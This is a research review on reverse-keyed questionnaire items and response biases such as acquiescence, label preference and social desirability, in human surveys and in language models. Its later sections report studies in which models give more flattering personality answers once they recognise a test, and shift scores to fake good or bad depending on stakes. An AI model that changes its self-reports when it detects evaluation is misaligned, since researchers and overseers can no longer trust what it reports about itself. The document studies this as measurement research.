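The results depend partly on requiring all items on a survey to have the same distances between their thresholds. When Gilbert and colleagues dropped this requirement, the loss on the SSIS stayed the same, the loss on the SCBE was no longer significant, and the gain on the ERC became significant. A second round of ratings, covering 470 children, gave nearly the same results as the first in a descriptive analysis. This agreement makes chance a less likely explanation, but it can't reveal a problem that both rounds share. The evidence for a loss is therefore strong on the SSIS and weak on the SCBE, while the ERC results suggest a gain.

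These surveys are also a poor test of negation. By the researchers' count, only three reverse-keyed items contain an explicit "not". Nearly all the others describe bad or worrying behaviour in affirmative sentences, so reverse keying and unfavourable content overlap almost completely. The four values of γ1 can't show which of the two matters.

Reverse-keyed items on the SCBE also cover at least two subjects, aggression ("Hits, bites or kicks other children") and withdrawal ("Timid, afraid"). A child who shows a lot of one may well show little of the other. Most of the forward-keyed items share one subject, getting along with other children. In a model with a single trait, both groups of reverse-keyed items can hardly have high discrimination, and rewording them would not change that.

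The four surveys provide no general human figure to compare language models with. The ratio of reverse-keyed to forward-keyed discrimination ranges from 0.67 on the SSIS to 1.17 on the ERC for the same children. A researcher who finds a ratio of 0.7 among language models needs human answers to the same questionnaire to know whether that is unusual.

### The switch at item 47

The SSIS has a feature that allows a better comparison. Its first 46 items are all forward-keyed and the remaining 30 are all reverse-keyed. If discrimination drops suddenly at item 47, something about the switch probably causes the drop, because tiredness or boredom should build up gradually. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Gilbert and colleagues added two terms to the equation for ln(a_i), where p_i is the item's position counted from the boundary:

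$$\gamma_2\,p_i+\gamma_3\,p_i\cdot\text{negative}_i$$

The model fits one straight line to the discriminations of the items before the boundary and another to those of the items after it, and γ1 is the jump between the two lines. The estimate was −0.361 with a standard error of 0.10, a loss of about 30% in discrimination. The researchers also shuffled the estimated discriminations among the 76 positions 1,000 times and refitted the model each time, which gave an approximate p-value of .007. Both lines were practically flat, so there was no sign of fatigue.

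The researchers checked whether the later items were harder to read, using the Flesch-Kincaid index, which estimates the school grade needed to understand a text from the length of its words and sentences. At the boundary, the reverse-keyed items were 1.36 grades easier, though the difference was well within the margin of error. Including readability in the model left γ1 at −0.35.

Careless raters were another possible cause. Someone who ticks "often" for every item gives a child high scores on the first 46 items and low scores on the recoded ones. To test this, Gilbert and colleagues left out the 15% of respondents whose answers varied least, and γ1 was still −0.33. This removes people who repeat one answer, but it would not remove people whose careless answers vary more.

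The researchers acknowledge that the cause might be the switch in framing rather than negative framing itself, and neither check rules this out. If the reverse-keyed items had come first, changing to forward-keyed items halfway through might have lowered the discrimination of the forward-keyed items. The data can't distinguish between these explanations because everyone saw the items in the same order.

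The content of the items also changes at item 47, contrary to the claim that only the framing does. The first 46 items are about social skills, such as saying "please", taking turns in conversations and showing concern for others. Later items include "Is preoccupied with object parts", "Has stereotyped motor behaviors" and "Has low energy or is lethargic". None of these is the opposite of an earlier item; a lethargic child, for example, may have excellent manners. Because most items are forward-keyed, θ on this survey is probably close to "social skills", and items about repetitive movements would be only weakly related to it however they were worded. The discontinuity is therefore good evidence that discrimination falls at item 47, but much weaker evidence that the wording is the reason.

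### The same statements in both wordings

Rewording the same statements avoids this difficulty. Suárez-Alvarez and colleagues gave 374 Spanish adults three forms of a 20-item questionnaire on self-efficacy, the belief that one can cope with tasks and obstacles. One form had only forward-keyed items ("I am able to overcome obstacles"), one had only reverse-keyed items ("I feel unable to overcome obstacles"), and one had ten of each. Everyone completed all three forms, at least a week apart and in varying order.

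The average discrimination was 1.86 on the forward-keyed form, 1.71 on the reverse-keyed form and 1.36 on the mixed form. Reversing every item therefore cost 8%, while reversing half of them cost 27%. The published values for single items make it possible to see which items suffered in the mixed form:

| Average discrimination | Forward-keyed form | Reverse-keyed form | Mixed form |
|---|---|---|---|
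| Ten items that are forward-keyed in the mixed form | 1.80 | 1.64 | 1.37 |
| Ten items that are reverse-keyed in the mixed form | 1.92 | 1.78 | 1.35 |

The ten forward-keyed items have the same wording in the first and last columns, but their discrimination falls by 24%, from 1.80 to 1.37. The ten reverse-keyed items, also with unchanged wording, fall by 24% too, from 1.78 on the reverse-keyed form to 1.35 on the mixed form. Both kinds of item discriminated less well when mixed with the other kind, and on the mixed form they discriminated almost equally well.

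An item's discrimination is always relative to the θ defined by the whole set of items. If forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items measure slightly different things, the θ of a mixed form is a compromise between them, and each item is less strongly related to it than to a θ defined only by items of its own kind. In the mixed form, a model with two correlated factors, one for each kind of item, did fit much better than a one-factor model (the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect, was .94 instead of .75). A low *a* in a mixed questionnaire therefore does not necessarily mean that the item is defective.

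In *How does item wording affect participants' responses in Likert scale?*, Zeng, Jeon and Wen (2024) tested four versions of a 20-item questionnaire on learning burnout, meaning exhaustion and loss of interest in one's studies. The original has 8 positively worded and 12 negatively worded items. The second version reverses the wording of every item, the third has only positive wording and the fourth only negative wording. Thirty graduate students rated how similar the two wordings of each item were in meaning, and the average was 8.04 out of 9. The researchers excluded 35 students who gave nearly the same answer throughout, which left 1,096, with 255 to 306 per version. Although the questionnaire is named for burnout, high scores indicate a positive attitude to learning, so the positively worded items are forward-keyed.

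For the mixed versions, Zeng and colleagues used a bifactor graded response model. It replaces a(θ − τ_k) with

$$a_G\,\theta+a_W\,\omega-d_k$$

where θ is the general trait, ω is the respondent's position on a wording factor, and d_k determines the threshold. There are two wording factors, one that affects only positively worded items and one that affects only negatively worded items. An item thus has one discrimination for the trait it is supposed to measure and another for whatever it shares only with items of the same wording.

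The general factor, which represents the trait, accounted for only 25% of the variance explained by the three factors in the original version and 41% in the reversed version. The reliability of the estimated trait was 0.65 and 0.73 in these two versions, which contained both wordings, compared with 0.92 and 0.93 in the versions with a single wording.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that positively worded items discriminate better and recommend using only those. The two versions with a single wording don't support this, because discrimination averaged 1.65 with positive wording and 1.72 with negative wording. The negative average is higher even though it includes one item that failed completely, with a discrimination of −0.06 compared with 1.13 for its positive counterpart.

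The conclusion rests largely on the mixed versions, where many negatively worded items had negative discriminations on the general factor. In the original version, the 12 negatively worded items averaged −0.77 and the 8 positively worded ones +0.21. A factor's direction is arbitrary, though, and reversing it gives +0.77 and −0.21, which makes the negatively worded items look better. In the reversed version, the same 12 statements, now positively worded, averaged 1.21, while the other 8 averaged 0.27. These 12 statements therefore dominate the general factor in both wordings. Statement 19 has by far the largest absolute value in both versions, with −3.40 in one and 3.49 in the other. The factor seems to depend more on the statements' content (or the mere fact that there are 12 of them) than on their wording.

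Students chose their own version, which is a limitation. Zeng and colleagues regard the choice as random because only a letter distinguished the versions. This seems reasonable, although somewhat more men and graduate students chose the original. The samples are also small for estimating the discrimination of individual items, so the averages are more reliable than the estimate for any one item.

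### Personality questionnaires

Results for personality questionnaires conflict more clearly. In *An IRT Examination of the Psychometric Functioning of Negatively Worded Personality Items*, Zickar and Sliter (2013) fitted the graded response model to pairs of adjectives from a checklist. The negatively worded items had lower discriminations and yielded almost no information. The two kinds of item differed less in a questionnaire with a more common format.

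Min, Zickar and Yankov (2018), in *Understanding item parameters in personality scales*, got the opposite result, with one of the same researchers on the team. They modelled discrimination as a function of four item features: negative wording, subtlety, social desirability and how easily people misunderstand the item. Gilbert and colleagues report that negative wording was associated with *higher* discrimination on four of the five Big Five subscales, but that the software gave no standard errors for these relationships, so it is unclear how many of the four are statistically significant. The study is a reason to doubt that negative wording always lowers discrimination, but it doesn't establish that negative wording raises it.

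*Does the Negatively-Worded Item Effect Exist in Personality Measures?* (Huang, 2015) combined discriminations and factor loadings from many studies in a meta-analysis. Negatively worded items did worse on scales for Agreeableness, Extraversion, Neuroticism and Openness, but positively worded items did worse on scales for Conscientiousness and Emotional Stability.

Neuroticism and Emotional Stability are opposite ends of the same dimension, so items about being calm are reverse-keyed on the first scale and forward-keyed on the second. These items apparently discriminate less well on both scales. If reverse keying itself were harmful, they should do worse on the first scale but better on the second. A likely reading is that statements about worry and bad moods separate people more sharply than statements about staying relaxed, however they are keyed.

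This could also explain some of the disagreement between the other studies. If a checklist and a questionnaire name a trait by opposite ends, or if their reverse-keyed items cover a different mix of subjects, they can produce opposite values of γ1 even when people handle negative wording the same way in both.

### Misreading and inattention

*Using Constrained Factor Mixture Analysis to Validate Mixed-Worded Psychological Scales* lists three causes of inconsistent answers: inattention, acquiescence, and difficulty working out what an item means or which answer fits. All three lead respondents to give similar answers to statements with opposite meanings, so telling the causes apart requires evidence from outside the questionnaire.

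A small share of misreadings can noticeably lower an item's estimated discrimination. If a share m of respondents answer a reverse-keyed item as if it were forward-keyed, and answers are spread evenly around the middle of the scale, the item's loading is multiplied by 1 − 2m, because each person who misreads the item cancels out one who reads it correctly. If about 9% of respondents misread the item, a loading of 0.74 falls to 0.61, which corresponds to a drop in discrimination from 2 to 1.4.

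Rates of that size do occur in the studies Steinmann reviews, which classified between 1% and 36% of respondents as inconsistent. Among fourth-graders in one international assessment, the share was 2% in Sweden and 36% in Honduras. Countries with lower average achievement tended to have more inconsistent students. This could be because weak readers have trouble with reversed statements, but it also fits inattention, since a student who doesn't care about the questionnaire may not care about the reading test either.

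Comparing age groups helps more. Younger children read less well than teenagers but are probably more diligent when nothing is at stake. Across 38 countries, fourth-graders gave inconsistent answers on a mathematics scale more often than eighth-graders did, which suggests misreading rather than carelessness. An eye-tracking study that Steinmann describes also supports misreading. Some respondents looked at negatively worded items for longer, so they were evidently paying attention, but they still answered inconsistently.

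The evidence is thinner for literate adults. Suárez-Alvarez and colleagues tested verbal comprehension with proverbs and found that people who understood them better had more similar scores on the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed forms. The correlation between comprehension and the discrepancy in scores was only −.18, so comprehension accounts for about 3% of the variation in discrepancies. If overlooking "not" were the main problem, items with a negation should do worse than items with an antonym. Suárez-Alvarez and colleagues saw no such pattern, and Huang's meta-analysis did not find the expected effect of negation either. The survey data of Gilbert and colleagues included hardly any negations that respondents could have overlooked.

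Min and colleagues found that items people tend to misunderstand have lower discrimination. In the same study, negative wording was associated with higher discrimination, so a negatively worded item isn't necessarily confusing.

People who answer at random lower the discrimination of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items alike, which leaves the ratio between them about the same. Inattention can create a difference only if it interacts with the keying, for instance when someone reads the first few statements and then repeats the same answer. Huang found larger losses for negatively worded items in samples with low motivation, which suggests this kind of inattention. One study in Steinmann's review related inconsistent answers to several abilities and personality traits at once. Low reading comprehension was the strongest predictor, followed by low conscientiousness, though conscientiousness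 was self-reported and is at best an indirect sign of care.

Gilbert and colleagues, however, found that their estimate barely changed when they left out the 15% of respondents whose answers varied least. Zeng and colleagues had also removed their most uniform respondents, and the two kinds of item still differed. Giving the same answer to every item therefore accounts for little of the gap in these two studies. It may well matter more in surveys where people have no reason to make an effort.

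### A wording factor or unfavourable content

A separate wording factor fits the rewording studies best, because it predicts that mixing the two kinds of item lowers the discrimination of both. The size of such a factor varies a great deal. In *Quantifying Effects of Item Wording and Multiple Sources of Measurement Error*, Vispoel, Lee and Chen (2026) studied 1,796 American students who rated their physical appearance twice, a week apart, on a balanced ten-item scale. Including wording factors improved the fit considerably, but they accounted for only 8.5% to 8.8% of the variance in total scores, divided almost equally between positive and negative wording.

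This effect is much smaller than the one in the burnout study, though the two figures measure slightly different things. Zeng and colleagues calculated each factor's share of the explained variance across single items. In a total score, the trait adds up over all ten items but each wording factor over only five, so wording accounts for a smaller share. A scale can therefore contain items with noticeable wording effects and still give a usable total.

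Wording factors can also persist over time. Vispoel and colleagues describe work by Marsh and colleagues in which the same young people completed a well-known self-esteem scale four times, from early in tenth grade to a year after high school. The best-fitting model had a trait factor and stable wording factors. A lasting habit of answering, or a lasting difference in how people think about their good and bad sides, could produce that stability, but momentary carelessness wouldn't.

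But a wording factor describes a pattern in the answers without explaining it. Elek and colleagues stress in *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* that researchers can identify such a factor only by assuming that reverse-keyed items relate to the trait as forward-keyed ones do, but in the opposite direction. Sensible answers, such as rejecting both "tall" and "short", can therefore show up as a wording factor. Acquiescence is another possible source, and on an unbalanced scale it can make the less common kind of item look weak.

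People reject an unflattering statement more firmly than they endorse the flattering version. In the study by Suárez-Alvarez and colleagues, 38% of respondents totally agreed with "I am able to organize my own work", but 48% totally disagreed with "I am incapable of organizing my own work". The adults who rated preschool children did something similar. According to the SSIS estimates, an average child has a 65% chance of being rated "never" on a typical reverse-keyed item, but only a 17% chance of being rated "almost always" on a typical forward-keyed one.

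When most ratings fall at one end of the scale, an item gives little information about the average child. But this changes the item's location, which need not affect its discrimination. On the ERC, adults also reported few problems, but the reverse-keyed items discriminated at least as well as the others. On the PLBS, the reverse-keyed items did not differ from the others in location, but their estimated discrimination was 14% lower. On the SSIS, reverse-keyed items remain less informative even among children with poor social skills, whose ratings are more spread out. At θ = −2, a typical reverse-keyed item provides half the information of a typical forward-keyed one (0.43 against 0.85), compared with 42% for an average child.

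The subject of an unfavourable item seems to affect its discrimination more than how rarely people endorse it. ERC items about mood swings and tantrums, which are close to the core of emotion regulation, discriminate well. The reverse-keyed items on the SSIS, which cover behaviours such as repetitive movements that have less to do with social skills, discriminate less well. No study discussed here varied subject, keying and negation independently, so part of what researchers have attributed to negative wording may be due to differences in subject.

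## Acquiescence and other response tendencies in language models

A language model that answers 5 to both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" may be agreeing with everything. It may also favour the number 5, or whichever option comes last. On an ordinary questionnaire these tendencies produce the same answers, and all are forms of response bias. Social desirability produces a different pattern, which looks like a trait.

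### How to tell the tendencies apart

An acquiescent model chooses by what the options mean, so it picks "strongly agree" wherever that option appears in the list. A model with a label preference favors a particular symbol, such as the number 5, the letter A or the word "no", and one with a position preference favors a particular place in the list. Social desirability depends on the item, because the model tends to agree with a flattering statement and disagree with its opposite.

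Reversing an item's content shows whether a model's answers depend on that content at all. Two changes to the scale then separate the remaining tendencies. A researcher can keep the numbers in place and reverse their verbal labels, so that 1 means "strongly agree" and 5 means "strongly disagree". Or the researcher can keep each number with its label and print the list from 5 down to 1. The table explains the answers to "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", in that order.

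| Respondent | Usual scale | Labels swapped | List printed from 5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with everything | agree, agree | agree, agree | agree, agree |
| Always picks the number 5 | agree, agree | disagree, disagree | agree, agree |
| Always picks the last option | agree, agree | disagree, disagree | disagree, disagree |
| Wants to look good | disagree, agree | disagree, agree | disagree, agree |
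| Really is calm | disagree, agree | disagree, agree | disagree, agree |

To distinguish a model that really is calm from one that gives calm answers because they look good, a researcher has to change how much a good impression matters or reword the items so that neither answer is flattering. No change to the response scale can distinguish the two.

Several studies swap the labels on the response scale. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) did so in a survey experiment that compared language models with people. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) did so on a seven-point scale for moral questions and averaged the scores from the two versions. Averaging cancels a preference for a number, but it can't recover the opinion that this preference hides. A model that always picks 7 strongly agrees in one version and strongly disagrees in the other, so its average score is a neutral 4.

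Swapping the labels on a whole questionnaire affects forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in the same way. A preference for the number 5 then pushes a model toward disagreeing with both kinds of item instead of agreeing with both. Meyer and colleagues propose swapping the labels on only half the items, which they describe as untested.

### Labels and positions

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) gave models questions from the American Community Survey and found that they favoured the option labelled A. The preference remained when A appeared in random positions, which suggests that the models were responding to the label and not only to its position.

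The order of response options can matter a lot in small models. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the response scale for a model with about 3.5 billion parameters, and the average answer moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a five-point scale, that is about 0.8 points, most of the distance between "neutral" and "agree".

Option order and labels mostly had small effects on the more recent models that *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested. In 82.7% of item-model combinations, the model gave the same answer in all 33 attempts, including 12 with the options reversed. Options gained only 2.1 percentage points from coming first, and changing which letter stood for which verdict had no effect. The exception was GPT-5-mini, which leaned toward the last option by 23.3 points on yes/no questions but toward the first by 15.8 points when it restated its answer openly. Researchers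 therefore can't measure a model's position preference once and subtract it from every other questionnaire.

### The agree-bias measure

Sühr and colleagues proposed a simple measure of the tendency to agree. They recode the reverse-keyed items and subtract their average from the average of the forward-keyed items. If F and R are the average answers to the two kinds of item before recoding, the agree bias is

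$$A = F-(6-R)=F+R-6$$

A respondent who answers 5 to every forward-keyed item and 1 to every reverse-keyed item has an agree bias of 0. One who always answers 5 has a bias of 4, and one who always answers 1 has a bias of −4.

The researchers gave a 50-item IPIP questionnaire for the Big Five to three models and compared them with 1,015,342 people who had taken it online. The average human bias was close to 0, compared with 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. With forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items weighted equally, the average answer was therefore 3.3 for GPT-4 and 3.75 for the other two models.

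GPT-4's bias was higher than that of 89% of the people, which is unusual but not statistically significant. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, the researchers rejected the hypothesis that the models' biases came from the human distribution (p < 0.005). These models are old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

Agree bias cannot separate acquiescence from a preference for the high end of the scale, and social desirability can also distort it. If a model answers 4 to flattering forward-keyed items and 1 to unflattering reverse-keyed ones, the recoded averages are 4 and 5, so its agree bias is −1, although it has no general tendency to disagree. Firm rejection of unflattering statements could therefore mask a real tendency to agree.

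People can also react unequally to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. *Measuring single constructs by single items* points out that balanced keying fully removes acquiescence only under unlikely assumptions, such as that both kinds of item elicit it equally.

### Questions that invite a yes

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen et al., 2023) tested acquiescence by rewording 176 opinion poll questions. One question asked whether the United States was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak. The reworded version began "Wouldn't you agree" and offered "yes" and "no". Nine models answered each version 50 times. The study also tested four other biases known from human surveys, and no model reacted as people do on all five. All nine also reacted to typos that make no difference to people.

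Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, objected that a "no" to "Wouldn't you agree?" is ambiguous. He used plainer wordings and far more questions (37,975 variations). Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, classified legal texts in nine tasks (seven in English, one in German and one in Polish). In the neutral version, he asked whether a clause was valid or void. In other versions, he asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?".

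Braun concluded that the models are biased toward the word "no" in English, whether it means agreement or disagreement. When a yes/no question replaced the neutral one in English, the models chose "no" 31% to 203% more often than they had chosen the equivalent second option. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish. These findings would contradict the bias toward agreement that Sühr and colleagues had reported.

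However, the counts for "Do you disagree?" don't support a preference for the word "no". Braun compared the number of "no" answers with the number of times a model chose the second option, "void", under the neutral wording. But "no" to this question means "valid", the first option. Under the neutral wording, Llama 3.1 8B chose "valid" 2,915 times and "void" 479 times. If it were consistent, it would answer "no" to "Do you disagree?" about 2,915 times. It did so 1,390 times, which Braun counts as a 190% increase over 479.

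A fairer test pairs "Do you agree?" with "Do you disagree?", much as a balanced scale pairs forward-keyed with reverse-keyed items. A consistent model says yes to exactly one question in each pair, so its average share of yes answers is 50%. Braun's counts for English give these shares:

| Model | Yes to "Do you agree?" | Yes to "Do you disagree?" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
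| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

Four of the five models answer yes too often, and GPT-4o is about even. In Polish the averages range from 53% to 81%, and in German from 43% to 67%. Misreading "disagree" as "agree" doesn't explain the English results for Mistral Small and Llama 3.3 70B, because it would have kept their share of yes answers near 40% on both questions. On this reading, Braun's data mostly agree with those of Sühr and colleagues, but they don't distinguish acquiescence from a preference for "yes" or for the first option, because the prompts always offered "yes" before "no".

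*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) reports biases toward both "yes" and "no" among 29 models. The models had to decide, for example, whether "Savir is probably going to be at the party" implies that he might be there. Some prompts asked whether the conclusion was true and others whether it was false. The researchers defined bias as a model's accuracy where "yes" is correct minus its accuracy where "no" is correct, so a model that always says yes scores +1.

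Fifteen models leaned toward yes and fourteen toward no. Small models had the most extreme scores, with Qwen3 0.6B at +0.84 and Gemma 4 E2B at −0.66. Among stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.10, Claude Opus 4.7 −0.25 and GPT-5.4-mini −0.34. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so these scores are for immediate answers.

Wording can change a model's yes-or-no answers drastically. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 78% of the time when the question began "Is it incorrect" or "Is it invalid", but only 21% of the time when it began "Is it not correct" or "Is it not valid". Its share of yes answers rose from 10% with the first pair to 66% with the second. In everyday English, though, "Is it not correct that...?", like "Wouldn't you agree?", often invites a yes from someone who thinks the statement is correct. The extra yes answers may therefore come from reading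 the question this way rather than from a tendency to agree.

### Agreement or misreading

In a rating-scale questionnaire, acquiescence should raise the answers to both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. But when most respondents are high on the trait, ignoring the reversal raises only the answers to reverse-keyed items.

In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had models answer a 68-item work survey as 100 real Lithuanian employees. The models included 47 ordinary language models, which generate text, and 14 "decision models", a new type that returns a probability for every point of a rating scale. On an acquiescence index that balances regular and reverse-keyed items, the median text-generating model scored 0.21 human standard deviations above people. The decision models ranged from 0.27 below people to 3.54 above.

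Solar Decide Flash agreed more than people did with both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, as acquiescence predicts. For Microsoft-Decision-1, almost all of the difference from people's answers came from reverse-keyed items. Its average answer to "I usually resist new ideas" was 3.86, compared with 1.86 for the employees. The researchers think that this model and several others misread reversed statements.

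They also measured the gap between each group's answers to the two kinds of item. Every model had a smaller gap than the employees, and Microsoft-Decision-1's was 0.21, compared with 2.00 for the employees. Misreading could explain a smaller gap, but so could avoiding the ends of the scale. People gave extreme answers 27% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini did so 2.4% of the time. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), an earlier audit of 37 models, also found that answers within one completed survey varied less for models than for people, with a standard deviation of 0.79 compared with 1.19. Explicitly instructing models to avoid such biases didn't eliminate the difference between models and people.

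All of these models were playing particular employees. The results say little about how much the same models agree when they answer as themselves.

### The socially desirable answer

A researcher can isolate social desirability by keeping the items the same and varying how obvious it is that the respondent is being assessed. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) did this in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* by varying how many items of a 100-item Big Five questionnaire they gave a model at once. A single item reveals little about the questionnaire's purpose, but when given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify them as coming from a personality test more than 90% of the time.

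As the number of questionnaire items given to GPT-4 in one batch grew from 1 to 20, its scores moved toward the desirable end on all five traits. Conscientiousness rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift was about 1.2 human standard deviations. Between 1 and 10 items, Llama 3 shifted by 0.98 standard deviations and Claude 3 Opus by 0.62. When the researchers told GPT-4 outright that it was taking a personality test, one item shifted its scores about as much as five items did without the announcement.

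Acquiescence might seem to explain some of this, so Salecha and colleagues rewrote the questionnaire in two ways:

| Version given to GPT-4 | Average shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Standard mixture of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items | 1.22 |
| All items forward-keyed | 1.15 |
| All items reverse-keyed, with negations | 0.54 |

Acquiescence alone can't explain why scores still moved in the desirable direction, since agreeing more with reverse-keyed items would have lowered scores on extraversion or conscientiousness. It also doesn't convincingly explain why reversing the items halved the shift. If acquiescence had inflated the shift in the forward-keyed version and reduced it in the reverse-keyed version, the shift in the standard mixture should be between the two, but it was the largest of the three. Difficulty with the negations fits the results better, although the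 study did not test it separately.

Newer experiments confirm that recent models' answers depend on what is at stake. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.3, everyday scenarios that measure Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Some prompts described the test as part of a job application or a court assessment, where a good impression helps, while others described situations where a bad impression helps. Most models lowered their scores when a good impression helped and raised them when a bad one did. Psychopathy scores shifted least consistently.

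Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, asked nine models to answer as 50 personas, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. They estimated each persona's traits with a graded response model and measured how far the estimates shifted between the two sets of answers. The shifts were large in all nine models on ordinary rating scales and much smaller when a model had to choose between two equally desirable statements.

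These effects are hard to compare with those in Salecha and colleagues' study, which are measured in human standard deviations. Okada and colleagues divide the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts across personas, so a small shift produces a large effect if it is nearly the same for every persona. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė warn of the same problem with a similar measure in their own data. An instruction to make a good impression also shows what a model can do on request, which may be more than it does by default.

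### Why balanced keys do not remove desirability

Suppose a model has an average level of neuroticism and would answer 3 to both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Social desirability moves the first answer down to 2 and the second up to 4. After recoding, both scores are 2. The model looks fairly calm, its answers are consistent, and its agree bias is 0. An acquiescent model would have answered 4 to both items, and recoding would have produced inconsistent scores of 4 and 2.

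Kreitchmann, Abad and colleagues (2019) explain in *Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales* that social desirability always raises the correlation between two affected items, whereas acquiescence raises it only when the items are keyed in the same direction. Social desirability therefore makes even a balanced scale look more reliable. For this reason, Meyer and colleagues count social desirability as trait variance in their study of 56 models.

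Removing the effect of social desirability statistically requires information from outside the scale. In a study of psychology students, Kreitchmann and colleagues could estimate acquiescence by adding to their model a general tendency to agree that affected every item equally. To estimate social desirability, they needed four extra items from a desirability scale. Even then, the estimate seemed to include part of the students' agreeableness. Being kind is both a trait and a way of making a good impression, and the answers alone don't separate the two.

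Models also differ in how strongly they favour desirable answers. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance in scores. Human raters judged 289 of the items, and those they rated more desirable tended to correlate more negatively with this dimension (r = −.385). Items about inner experience tended to correlate positively (r = .225).

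An item can therefore separate models sharply because some give more flattering answers than others. But desirability and five other item properties together account for only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly and in which direction items relate to the dimension.

### When every model rejects the same statement

Strong social desirability can also make an item useless. In the earlier example, where "I worry about things" has a discrimination of 2, two models with neuroticism levels of −0.5 and +0.5 give average answers of 2.52 and 3.48. If social desirability moves both models down by three standard deviations, the averages become 1.02 and 1.14. The difference shrinks from 0.96 points to 0.12, and a researcher who records one answer from each model will probably see two 1s.

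Psychologists call this a floor effect. The models still differ by one standard deviation and the discrimination in the formula is still 2, but their answers hardly differ. Flattering items can have the same problem at the top of the scale, where every model answers 5.

Language models' confidence ratings can show a ceiling effect. When models in *Beyond Confidence* (2026) rated their confidence from 1 to 10, 37.3% of the ratings were 10. On tasks where the ratings varied more, they better predicted whether answers were correct.

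Evidence of floor and ceiling effects in personality questionnaires is mixed. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) looked for them in models' Big Five answers and found none, but Plisiecki and colleagues had a rule for removing items on which all models gave the same answer. Floor effects are probably most common among very unflattering statements, such as "Cheat to get ahead", and less of a problem with milder ones, such as "I worry about things". Models that avoid extreme answers could also cluster at 2 instead of 1, which would lose the same amount of information.

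Bäckström and Björklund (2013), in *Social desirability in personality inventories*, found that people's answers to an item tend to depend more on desirability when the item's average rating, after recoding, is high. They asked psychology undergraduates to rewrite the items in more neutral terms. The new items were less affected by desirability and still measured essentially the same five traits with similar reliability.

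Floor effects depend on whether an item is unflattering rather than on how it is keyed. The unflattering items on a responsibility scale are mostly reverse-keyed, so they would lose their variation first, but on a neuroticism scale they are forward-keyed, and the reverse-keyed items might separate models better.

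## Trait and response bias in the differences between models

A response bias that all models share does little to distort comparisons between them. Meyer and colleagues therefore asked how much of the variation between models comes from the trait and how much from bias. On a Big Five questionnaire, they attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to bias, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people.

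### 56 models and 29 instruments

Of the 56 models, 46 are open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The other ten are proprietary: three Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.4, two Qwen models, one Gemini and one Grok. The models completed the IPIP-NEO-300 and a battery of questionnaires and tasks about risk. The human comparison samples were 20,993 people for the IPIP-NEO-300 and 1,507 people, tested in a laboratory, for the risk battery.

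The main analysis counts every scale or task as a separate instrument. The IPIP-NEO-300 provides five, one for each trait, and the risk battery provides 21 questionnaire scales and three tasks. Some of these 29 instruments have only forward-keyed items, while others are balanced.

Tasks can have reverse-keyed items too. For example, a respondent might choose between two gambles, where the riskier one is option B in the first problem and option A in the second. A respondent who likes risk picks B and then A, while one who prefers the letter B picks it both times and looks risk-seeking in the first problem and cautious in the second.

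### A test that uses raw averages

Meyer and colleagues assume that respondent i's answer to item j is

$$x_{ij}=m+k_j(\theta_i-m)+b_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 for answers from 1 to 5. The keying k_j is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, b_i is the respondent's bias, and ε_ij is noise. The trait θ is on the same scale as the answers. A respondent with θ = 4 and no bias gives an average answer of 4 to forward-keyed items and 2 to reverse-keyed ones. With a bias of 0.5, the averages are 4.5 and 2.5.

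Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. Before recoding, a respondent's average answers to forward-keyed items (F) and reverse-keyed items (R) are then

$$F=\theta+b,\qquad R=2m-\theta+b$$

A higher trait level raises F and lowers R, whereas a higher bias raises both. Across respondents, the covariance of the two averages is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(F,R)=\sigma_b^2-\sigma_\theta^2$$

which is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. If it is negative, respondents differ more in the trait than in bias. If it is positive, they differ more in bias.

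The correlation also shows by how much. If trait and bias are independent, F and R both have a variance of σ_θ² + σ_b², so

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_b^2-\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_\theta^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_b^2}=\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

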